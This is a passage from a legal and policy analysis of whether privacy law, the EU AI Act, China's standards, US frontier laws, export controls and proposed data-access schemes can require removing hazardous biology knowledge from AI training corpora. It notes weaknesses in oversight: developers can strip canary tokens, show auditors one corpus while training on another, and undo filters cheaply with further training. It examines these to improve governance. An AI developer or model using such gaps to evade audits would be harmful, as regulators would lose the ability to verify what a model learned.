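Most of the leading developers of general-purpose models are American, but the United States has no general federal privacy law. Minimisation rules come mainly from the states. By June 2026, 22 states had privacy laws, according to supporters of a national standard quoted in IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). The state rules resemble the European one, but they typically exempt information that is already public, which is a large difference.

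### California's test of reasonable expectations

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) requires a business's handling of personal data to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which the business collected the data, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. The Act protects California residents ("consumers") and applies to companies above certain size thresholds. It usually does not apply to a university laboratory that trains a model.

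The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) turn this into two tests. Under the first, the purpose must match what consumers would reasonably expect, given their relationship with the business, the type and source of the data, and what the business told them. For example, users of a flashlight app would not expect it to collect their location. People who store files with a cloud service would not expect the company to use those files to develop unrelated facial recognition.

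If the purpose is acceptable, the business must also show that its processing is necessary and proportionate. Necessity and proportionality depend on the minimum data the purpose requires, the possible negative impacts on consumers, and any safeguards against those impacts.

The expectations test could help the proposal, because a developer cannot pass it simply by choosing a broad purpose. Someone who posted on a small forum in 2009 had no relationship with an AI company and probably did not expect to help train a chatbot. But this reasoning applies equally to hazardous and harmless posts, so it gives no particular reason to remove the hazardous ones.

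The second test comes closer to covering danger. Any Californian whom a weapon might injure is a consumer, and the agency's rules on risk assessments list physical harm among the negative impacts a business may consider. However, the rules treat physical harm as a harm to privacy that results from processing personal data, so, as in Europe, the danger from a laboratory method would probably not count.

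A business must carry out a risk assessment before it processes sensitive personal data or trains certain technologies, such as facial recognition or systems that make hiring decisions without human involvement. The list does not include training a general-purpose model, but a developer that lets customers use its model for such decisions might have to do an assessment. It would then have to state a specific purpose, and "to improve our services" is too generic under the regulations. This requirement is stricter than the EDPB's draft advice, although "to answer questions about infectious disease" would probably be specific enough.

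California has little experience enforcing the rule. On May 8, 2026, its attorney general announced a proposed $12.75 million settlement with General Motors over vehicle data (Fisher Phillips, *California Secures Record $12.75 Million CCPA Settlement*). Pillsbury's *California AG Announces Largest CCPA Penalty to Date* (2026) describes the case as the state's first public enforcement action focused on minimisation. DLA Piper (2026) warns against reading much into one case, particularly since the state also accused the company of misrepresentation. The firm estimates that minimisation is a basis for roughly 10% of privacy enforcement decisions worldwide and a smaller share in the United States.

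### Maryland's test of what the consumer requested

The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, is stricter. A company may collect a consumer's personal data only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain "a specific product or service requested ...". Collection of sensitive data, such as health information, must be strictly necessary for that product or service. A company cannot justify collecting more by disclosing its own purposes for the data.

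Applied literally, this rule would bar developers from scraping the personal data of people who have requested nothing from them. If a developer copies someone's blog, none of that person's data is necessary to provide something they requested. In Bloomberg Government's *AI's Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2025), the privacy lawyer D. Reed Freeman Jr. concludes that "You can't train" under a state law that limits companies to using data for the purpose for which consumers provided it.

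Maryland's rule would also avoid the problem of broad purposes, because it applies whether or not a developer wants its model to know virology. But it would exclude text on every subject, and only to the extent that the text contains personal data about people in Maryland. The act's definition of a consumer also leaves out people acting in a commercial or employment context, so a scientist who writes a paper as part of a job may have no protection under it, even as the paper's named author.

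### What the exemption for public information leaves

The California and Maryland rules do not cover most scraped text. The California Legislature's *AB-1008 California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024) excludes information from public government records from the CCPA's definition of personal information. It also excludes information that a business reasonably believes the consumer or "widely distributed media" lawfully made public, and truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public concern. Maryland has a similar exemption for publicly available information.

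The four test documents used earlier for European law come out quite differently here.

| Document found on the open web | Likely position in California |
|---|---|
| Virology paper with named authors | Exempt, including the authors' names, because they published it |
| Bare viral genome | Not covered, because it contains no personal data |
| Pseudonymous blog post describing a software flaw | Exempt, because the blogger published it |
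| List of laboratory staff with home addresses | Covered if someone leaked it, but exempt if it comes from public government records |

The wider reading of "personal data", which treats a whole paper as information about its author, would barely help the proposal in the United States. Even if a California court adopted that reading, the paper would be exempt because its author chose to publish it.

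The rules still cover stolen and leaked records, posts their authors restricted to a specific audience, biometric data that a business collected without people's knowledge, and what users type into a chatbot. Some of this material, such as a protocol leaked from a private discussion group, could be hazardous, but the developer could remove the names and keep the protocol, as in Europe.

The CCPA's definition of publicly available information leaves unclear how obscure a website can be and still count as widely distributed media, and what gives a developer a reasonable basis for believing that billions of pages went online lawfully. A court that read the exemption for such information narrowly would bring more personal data within the law, but the law would still not cover viral genomes.

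In 2024 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, proposed a bill under which information would no longer count as publicly available if a company gathered it from websites by automated mass extraction. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), industry groups objected that public information does not become private because of how someone accesses it, and that the change would violate the First Amendment. Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove that provision.

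The bill that became law instead specifies that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Francis, Do and Gray point out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that this wording leaves open whether a model itself contains such information. They also describe a legislative analysis that lists excluding a person's information from the training data as one way to comply with that person's deletion request. Such exclusion is a kind of pretraining filter that selects text by person rather than by subject.

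### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. It relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and on a separate law that protects children's privacy online. Three cases show how the remedy works.

| Company | Conduct the FTC alleged | Legal basis | What the company had to delete |
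|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo storage company (2021) | Misled users about when it applied face recognition, and kept photos after users deactivated their accounts | Deception | The retained photos, face data created without consent, and models developed with users' photos |
| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Collected data from children through a weight-loss app without proper parental notice and consent | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | The improperly collected data and any models built with them |
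| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (2023) | Used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters | Unfairness, and breach of an earlier FTC order | Customers' images and any models derived from them |

The first two orders aimed to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had. If Everalbum had been allowed to delete the photos but keep the face recognition software, it would have kept most of the photos' value. Rite Aid's case concerned the use of data more than its collection, because the company's system led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent people.

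The FTC issued these orders because of how the companies had treated the people in the data, not because the content was dangerous. It would presumably have objected just as much if the resulting models were harmless. Everalbum could have built an equally capable model from photos of people who consented. A developer that lawfully obtains a published virology paper has committed no comparable wrong, so the FTC has no reason to make it delete what its model learned.

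Like the European power to erase an entire model, a model-deletion order is badly suited to removing a single subject. ArentFox Schiff's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Data Minimization, and the Gold Rush* calls the remedy a "death penalty" for an AI product. All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided the limits of the FTC's power when a company resists.

The FTC has also applied minimisation more directly to AI training. After it accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant for too long, three commissioners wrote that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law". A company cannot keep data indefinitely just because they might improve an algorithm. This counters the argument that training always needs more data, but only where the company had a duty to delete the data.

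Section 5's ban on unfair practices could in theory go further, because it is not limited to personal data. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The FTC might argue, without relying on data minimisation, that releasing a model that teaches people to make weapons meets this test. It would have to show that injury was likely, which is difficult for a rare catastrophe, and that the model's benefits did not outweigh it.

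### Why removing published knowledge raises a free-speech problem

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how governments can regulate speech. It does not stop a company from filtering its own training data, and it may protect the company's choice of what to include. But it may prevent a government from requiring the filter. If a state ordered developers to remove published research on how viruses spread, the law would apply to texts because of their subject. Courts usually uphold such content-based restrictions on speech only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

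Courts have not settled whether training counts as speech. The best precedent for developers is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law. Drug companies had been using pharmacy records of what each doctor prescribed to decide how to market to that doctor. Vermont barred this use unless the doctor consented, but allowed others, including researchers, to use the same data. Vermont argued that it was regulating conduct and access to information. The Court answered that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", and that Vermont had singled out particular speakers and content.

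A developer could argue that a training corpus is likewise information it needs to speak, and that a ban on virology data singles out one subject. This argument is stronger for published papers than it was for prescription records, which pharmacies collected partly because the law required them to.

Developers can also cite cases about source code. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software, and two academics who wanted to publish code online challenged the rules. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected expression, although the full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court reached a similar conclusion because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. If code that performs a task can be speech, a model does not necessarily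 lose protection because it also performs tasks.

The analogy is weaker for a model's parameters, because people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. Protection for code also has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted what the program did. A state could similarly argue that it objects to a model's ability to guide someone through making a weapon, not to any idea in the training data. But deleting texts because of what they teach looks more like content regulation than a limit on what the finished model may do.

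Sorrell leaves some room for privacy law. The Court suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed the sale or disclosure of the records in only a few narrow circumstances. A general minimisation rule has the same advantage because it applies to data on every subject. But a rule applied evenly does not single out virology for removal, and if a state applies it more strictly to virology because virology is dangerous, the rule loses the neutrality that made it easier to defend.

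### How a narrow rule might survive

The First Amendment allows the government to restrict technical information in some circumstances. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had relied largely on public sources. Federal law also makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends them to use it for a violent crime or knows that they plan to. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes.

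Preventing mass death is about as compelling as a government interest can be, so whether courts upheld a law would probably depend on how narrow and effective it was. A state's best chance would be a rule limited to detailed instructions for making or releasing specific weapons. The state could support the rule with evidence from weapons experts and exempt vetted laboratories. Such a rule would still let scientists publish and the public read, so it would be milder than the order against *The Progressive*.

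A rule modelled on the filters in the experiments would be much harder to defend. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged so much harmless text that the state would suppress a large amount of ordinary biology to remove a small amount of dangerous text. The state would also have to explain why filtering is worthwhile when an agent can look up the missing papers and further training can cheaply restore the knowledge to a small downloadable model. A court might ask whether blocking dangerous answers or restricting access would achieve as much with less effect on lawful information.

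The precedents for narrow limits have weaknesses too. The government abandoned its case against *The Progressive* after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. The criminal law depends on what the teacher intends or knows, and a developer that copies the web has no particular intention about any one paper. *Humanitarian Law Project* concerned help to known terrorist groups, while a pretraining filter would apply before the model had any users. The cases suggest that some limit on weapons instructions could survive, but none comes close to approving the removal of published science from a training corpus.

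### Privacy bills in Congress

A federal minimisation law could replace the states' rules with a single standard. When Kak testified in 2024, the leading proposal was the American Privacy Rights Act, which would have required companies to limit their handling of personal data to what they needed for a requested service or another listed purpose. Kak argued that such a rule would restrain AI companies where consent does not, because it would apply regardless of what users agreed to.

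One of Kak's examples was Recall, a Microsoft feature that continuously takes screenshots of a user's activity. A company that had to show that collecting this data was proportionate might never have announced the feature. Kak also argued that purpose limitation could stop the largest technology companies from endlessly combining data from their different services, a practice that gives them an advantage over competitors.

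This is persuasive for data that companies collect from their own users, but Kak's testimony deals much less with published text. The American Privacy Rights Act also exempted publicly available information. If it had passed, it might have restricted training on private emails but not on virology papers. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

The main Republican proposal since then is the SECURE Data Act, which a House subcommittee considered on June 3, 2026. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that supporters presented it as an American alternative to Europe's rules. IANS reports that critics said it would weaken stronger state laws and favour large technology companies. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the full committee, argued for lighter regulation, saying that the United States is competing with China to innovate, not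 with Europe to regulate.

*Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), an overview by the compliance software vendor Captain Compliance, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September. Any bills that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a House that Democrats will control.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three steps. An executive order of December 11, 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought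 comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law. The courts have not settled the question. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

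The FTC's approach could affect a state law that required filtering. The executive order asked the agency to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. A developer might claim that removing accurate virology from its training data alters outputs in this way. The claim seems weak, because a model that outputs "I don't know" is not deceiving anyone, but filtered models sometimes give fluent wrong answers instead.

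The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. An earlier draft from the two would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. On November 19 Trahan proposed that any state law more protective than the federal one should stand.

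The three areas overlap more with state laws on frontier AI safety than with privacy law, and the bill preserves laws that apply generally, as California's and Maryland's minimisation rules do. Under the bill, states could apparently also regulate what goes into a training corpus, since that is not one of the three areas. A state that banned hazardous text from training corpora would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which Congress cannot waive.

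## Rules that name the hazard directly

Data minimisation affects hazardous text only through the personal data in it. Other rules and proposals deal with dangerous training data, or with dangerous information in general, more directly. It helps to judge them by whether they cover non-personal data, define the hazard and specify how much removal is enough, and by who can check the removal.

Data minimisation does poorly on the first three. It does better on the fourth, because supervisory authorities can demand a developer's records, though their staff would be looking for personal data, such as telephone numbers, rather than information about pathogens.

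### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the systemic risks.

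The Act therefore covers help with biological weapons whether or not the training data include personal data. But Article 55 concerns what a model can do and does not require a developer to remove anything from the training data.

Filtering appears instead in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote to help developers comply. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to "appropriate" safety mitigations and gives eight examples. One is "filtering and cleaning training data". Others include monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. The list ends in "and/or", so a signatory may choose among them.

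The Code's example of filtering is removing data that could give a model bad tendencies, such as written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer. It does not mention weapons knowledge there. The example is an odd choice, since O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering works on knowledge and not on propensities. A recital elsewhere in the Code comes closer by encouraging methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

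The Code is voluntary and creates no binding obligations, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains. Developers may show compliance in other ways, and following the Code does not conclusively prove it. So EU law does not currently require a pretraining filter for hazardous knowledge.

A regulator could still argue that the Code requires signatories to filter training data. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art, unless a less advanced method conclusively rules out the risk. They must also record why they chose one practice over another. If most leading developers filtered out weapons-related biology, a signatory that didn't would need a good explanation. It might have one, because mitigations under the Code are meant to withstand attacks such as further training, and the effects of the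 filters tested so far are easy to undo once an attacker has the weights.

The Code sets no figure for how much hazardous material developers must remove from the corpus. Signatories define risk tiers, mostly by what the model can do, and may proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable with a safety margin. This seems a better test than counting documents. Roland and colleagues' larger filtered models knew more about the removed subjects than their smaller ones, so a filter that is adequate for a small model could be inadequate for a larger one. The weakness of the test is that each developer defines acceptable risk for itself.

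Specialised biology models mostly fall outside these duties. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, so the largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments took about

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (315 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹

operations, roughly 1,800 times below the Act's threshold. Such a model is probably not general-purpose anyway. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes the wider objection that thresholds set on the model alone miss the role of data, because a fairly small model can match a larger one if its training data are specific enough. The Code's safety drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

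### What the AI Office can see and order

Annex XI of the Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document the type and origin of their training data and the methods used to curate it, explicitly including cleaning and filtering. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request this documentation. Under the Code, a signatory's report on a model with systemic risk must also describe every safety mitigation and its limitations.

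The public sees much less. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, using a Commission template in which they describe what they did to remove illegal content. Published virology papers are legal, so a developer could complete that part without revealing whether its corpus contains any.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require measures to reduce risk, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent those requests on August 24, 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk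 models. An amending law has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and later, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect these powers.

The AI Office is better placed than a data protection authority to judge a virology corpus, because its job includes weapons risks and a panel of 60 independent experts supports it. But it is short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

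Timing is another difficulty, because a signatory must send the AI Office its report before putting the model on the market, and pretraining has normally finished by then. Filtering the training data at that point would mean retraining the model, so the Office would be more likely to accept restricted access or blocked outputs. The report must also describe the signatory's plans for developing the model over the next six months, including new safety measures, which gives the Office a chance to raise filtering before the next training run.

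### China's limits on what a corpus may contain

China has the most detailed official rules on the content of training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, intended mainly for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, but it matters in practice because it supports the official filing procedure for those services. An earlier version, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, required providers to submit a safety assessment when they filed.

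The standard requires a provider to assess a random sample of each source, whether a website, a data supplier or an open dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, the provider must sample the data again and apply the same limit, then filter all the data that remain, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.

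An appendix describes how to test the result, separately for text, images, audio and video:

- In a manual check, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass.
- In a technical check, software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

A provider can measure its corpus against these numbers, which it cannot do with Article 5(1)(c). But the 29 risks covered by "illegal and unhealthy" include subversion, separatism, pornography, discrimination, trade secrets and defamation, not weapons science. Detailed instructions for a biological weapon might count as endangering national security or as content that other laws prohibit, but an ordinary virology paper would not.

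The numbers also suit common content better than rare content. Suppose that all 4,000 items in the manual check pass. A standard rule for samples with no failures gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

3 ÷ 4,000 = 0.075%

That would allow about 307,000 bad documents in a corpus the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues filtered, which had about 410 million web documents. The technical check covers far more text, but a 2% failure rate in the same corpus would be 8.2 million documents, which could include every dangerous biology paper ever published. A limit of this kind makes less sense for hazardous knowledge than for insults, where a few more or less hardly matter. Shilov and colleagues and Rathi and Radford both found that the first few documents to get through a filter weaken it the most.

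The standard covers personal data in a separate clause, which requires the individual's consent. So Chinese regulators did not try to base their content limits on privacy law, and a document can meet one requirement and fail the other.

The same standards committee addressed hazardous knowledge much more directly in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024, which advises developers to exclude sensitive data in high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is only guidance and sets no threshold or test. China also finalised a standard specifically for pretraining and fine-tuning data in April 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the 2024 draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* and noted that it had not found a public copy of the final text.

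### California's and New York's frontier laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state. The Act does not require developers to filter training data or to disclose whether they do.

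An exception in its definition of catastrophic risk would also weaken any attempt to read such a duty into it. The definition excludes information a model provides if the public can already find it in substantially similar form elsewhere, and most of what a pretraining filter removes is public text. A model that explains and combines hundreds of papers arguably provides something no single source contains, but the state would have to prove that.

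New York's RAISE Act as amended, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach. It adds an oversight office in the state's financial regulator but no rule on what training data may contain.

A less prominent Californian law, AB 2013, does cover training data. Developers of generative AI must post a general description of their datasets, including whether the data contain personal information and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them. A company that removed virology papers for safety reasons would presumably have to mention it, but the law does not require companies to explain why they removed nothing.

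### Export control and classification

Governments controlled technical information long before language models existed. Export controls restrict sending certain technology abroad, including unpublished know-how for producing listed pathogens. Classification restricts access to information that a government holds or controls. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act goes further, restricting nuclear weapons design information even when a private person works it out.

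Export controls apply to information about things rather than people, and they define that information in more detail than any AI law. But they barely affect a web corpus, because both American and European export rules exempt information that is already public. The exemption is sensible, since a licence cannot stop a foreign reader from opening a journal. As a result, these rules do not stop a developer from copying a paper once it is online. They are more likely to apply to a company that trains a model on its own unpublished laboratory files and then offers the model abroad.

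Export rules gave the Dutch government some control over a bird flu paper for a few months, until it was published. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier and colleagues wrote the paper, on how the virus could become transmissible between mammals. The government insisted that they needed an export licence to send the manuscript to the American journal *Science*. Fouchier applied under protest, received the licence, and published in June 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds.

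Filtering is also harder when the hazardous information is classified. A developer without security clearance may not be allowed to know exactly which facts the government considers most dangerous, so it cannot write a filter for them. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration partly solved this problem in 2025, when the agency supplied indicators of concern and Anthropic used them to develop a classifier for nuclear topics. That classifier screens users' conversations, but a similar arrangement could work for filtering a training corpus.

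### Controlling new pathogen data before publication

If governments cannot control text once it is published, they could act earlier. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, proposing five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data. Maiwald and James Black, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the filtering experiments with biological models.

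| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genomes, proteins and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and limits on downloads |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses that infect humans | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
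| 4 | Data on variants with pandemic potential that are more dangerous than known natural strains | Advance screening and the strictest security |

At the upper levels, researchers would bring their code to the data instead of downloading the data. They could train a model there, but they could not take away the raw parameters if the data were among the most hazardous. By default, the environment would hold only the variables needed for the researcher's stated aims. This is data minimisation applied to viruses instead of people, without the legal basis, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they took inspiration from work on protecting private data. The method suits data about viruses well, even though the GDPR's definition of personal data does not extend to them.

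The proposal also addresses the main weakness of filters on downloadable models, which are cheap to undo when the missing data are public. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that open release would be less worrying if developers and data holders controlled the necessary data. This can only work for data that do not exist yet, because the old sequences remain in public databases. The gain would have to come mostly from new laboratory measurements of what mutations do, which cost more to produce than sequences.

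The framework's assumption that models need those measurements to predict dangerous traits is uncertain. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses thrive. If larger models generalise in this way, the levels would have to change. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, considers it unresolved whether controls could cover only human pathogens or would have to cover much more of biology.

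Another worry is that the controls could delay the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), whose author admires the proposal, asks how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the data restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This answers most of the objection, but scientists must first recognise the outbreak, and they do so partly by sharing data early.

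Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They draw on experience with the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data. They also want the rules to bind everyone. Earlier US policies on risky biological research applied only to institutions that accepted federal grants, which left private companies free to ignore them.

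### Governing models through their data

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) make the broadest proposal in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*. They want mandatory filtering of training data, with government setting the criteria and auditors checking compliance. Developers and data vendors would have to report on their datasets, and vendors would also have to verify their customers' identities.

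Another proposal is to use canary tokens, which are unique strings that a data producer hides in a dataset. If a model can later reproduce the string, the producer knows that the developer trained on the data. The operators of a virus database could use tokens to catch a developer who had promised to exclude their data. But a careful developer could remove the tokens, and models rarely reproduce text they have seen only a few times, so a model's failure to reproduce a token would be weak evidence that the developer kept the promise.

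Hausenloy and colleagues do not define "harmful" data, which leaves the hardest part of the work to the government. O'Brien and colleagues' strict and two-stage filters classified millions of documents differently, even though both targeted the same subject. Without written criteria, an auditor can't check whether a filter removes the right documents.

Their most relevant suggestion is to extend the GDPR and the CCPA to data that could produce unsafe AI. This is close to the proposal to use data minimisation against hazardous knowledge, but it calls for a change in the law, which makes sense only if the present law does not already restrict such data. Extending the scope alone would not be enough. If the legislature added pathogen data to the GDPR and left Article 5(1)(c) as it is, a developer could still justify keeping the data by stating a broad purpose, so the new law would need its own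 test of danger.

### What developers disclose about their filters

For now, most filtering of hazardous knowledge is voluntary. Besides Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro and the omission of viruses from Evo 2, the clearest example from a large company is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to their model card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, which means it had been filtering weapons-related material for more than a year.

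The card does not give the share of documents removed, the filter's error rate, or the scores of a model trained without the filter. The system card for GPT-5, from the same month, describes filters that reduce personal information and block harmful content such as sexual material involving minors, also without figures. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 mentions, in general terms, removing duplicates and classifying data. O'Brien and colleagues, with far fewer resources, published all the numbers that these cards leave out. In November 2026, *The Conscience Fallacy* still described training data as the subject on which developers are most opaque.

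Companies have some good reasons to withhold details about their filtering and training data. A list of removed documents would show an attacker what to read, and a description of the corpus could help competitors or copyright claimants. But neither risk applies to a percentage or a pair of test scores, which outsiders need to tell whether a filter is thorough or token.

### How the instruments compare

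| Instrument | Covers non-personal data | Defines the hazard | Says how much removal is enough | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR data minimisation | No | No | Only relative to the developer's purpose | Supervisory authorities |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | By type of risk, not type of text | No, but the remaining risk must be acceptable | The AI Office |
| China's 2025 standard | Yes | Yes, but weapons science is not listed | Yes, with numerical limits | The provider, then regulators |
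| California's and New York's frontier laws | Yes, though they regulate models rather than data | By type and scale of harm | No | State officials, mainly from developers' reports |
| Export control and classification | Yes, but export control exempts published information | Yes, sometimes in secret | They restrict access instead | Licensing and security agencies |
| Biosecurity Data Levels (proposed) | Yes, for new data | Yes, provisionally | They restrict access instead | Review committees and a new board |
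| Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal | Yes | No | Left to government | Auditors |
| Voluntary filtering | Yes | Privately | Privately | Usually nobody outside the company |

Data minimisation does have one advantage over the AI Act's systemic-risk duties and the state frontier laws: it also applies to small developers. A university laboratory that trains a small model on scraped papers has minimisation duties in Europe but no duties under SB 53.

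The instruments with the most precise definitions cover the narrowest material. A law can list virus families and types of measurement, but it is far harder to list the paragraphs of ordinary prose that would help someone make a weapon. A law on text would probably have to rely on a classifier, with the legislature or an agency setting the subject and the acceptable error rate. China has already put such numbers into an official standard. O'Brien and colleagues showed that scanning every document takes little compute, so an authority looking for rare documents would have little reason to check only a sample of 4,000.

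Checking would still be difficult, because a developer could show an auditor one corpus and train on another. *The Conscience Fallacy* points out that a government can detect large-scale training from the computing power it uses, but cannot tell from this what the data were. Testing the finished model avoids the problem, and the AI Office already has the power to do it. If the model answers detailed questions about a subject that the developer says it removed from the training data, either the filter failed or the developer did not use it.
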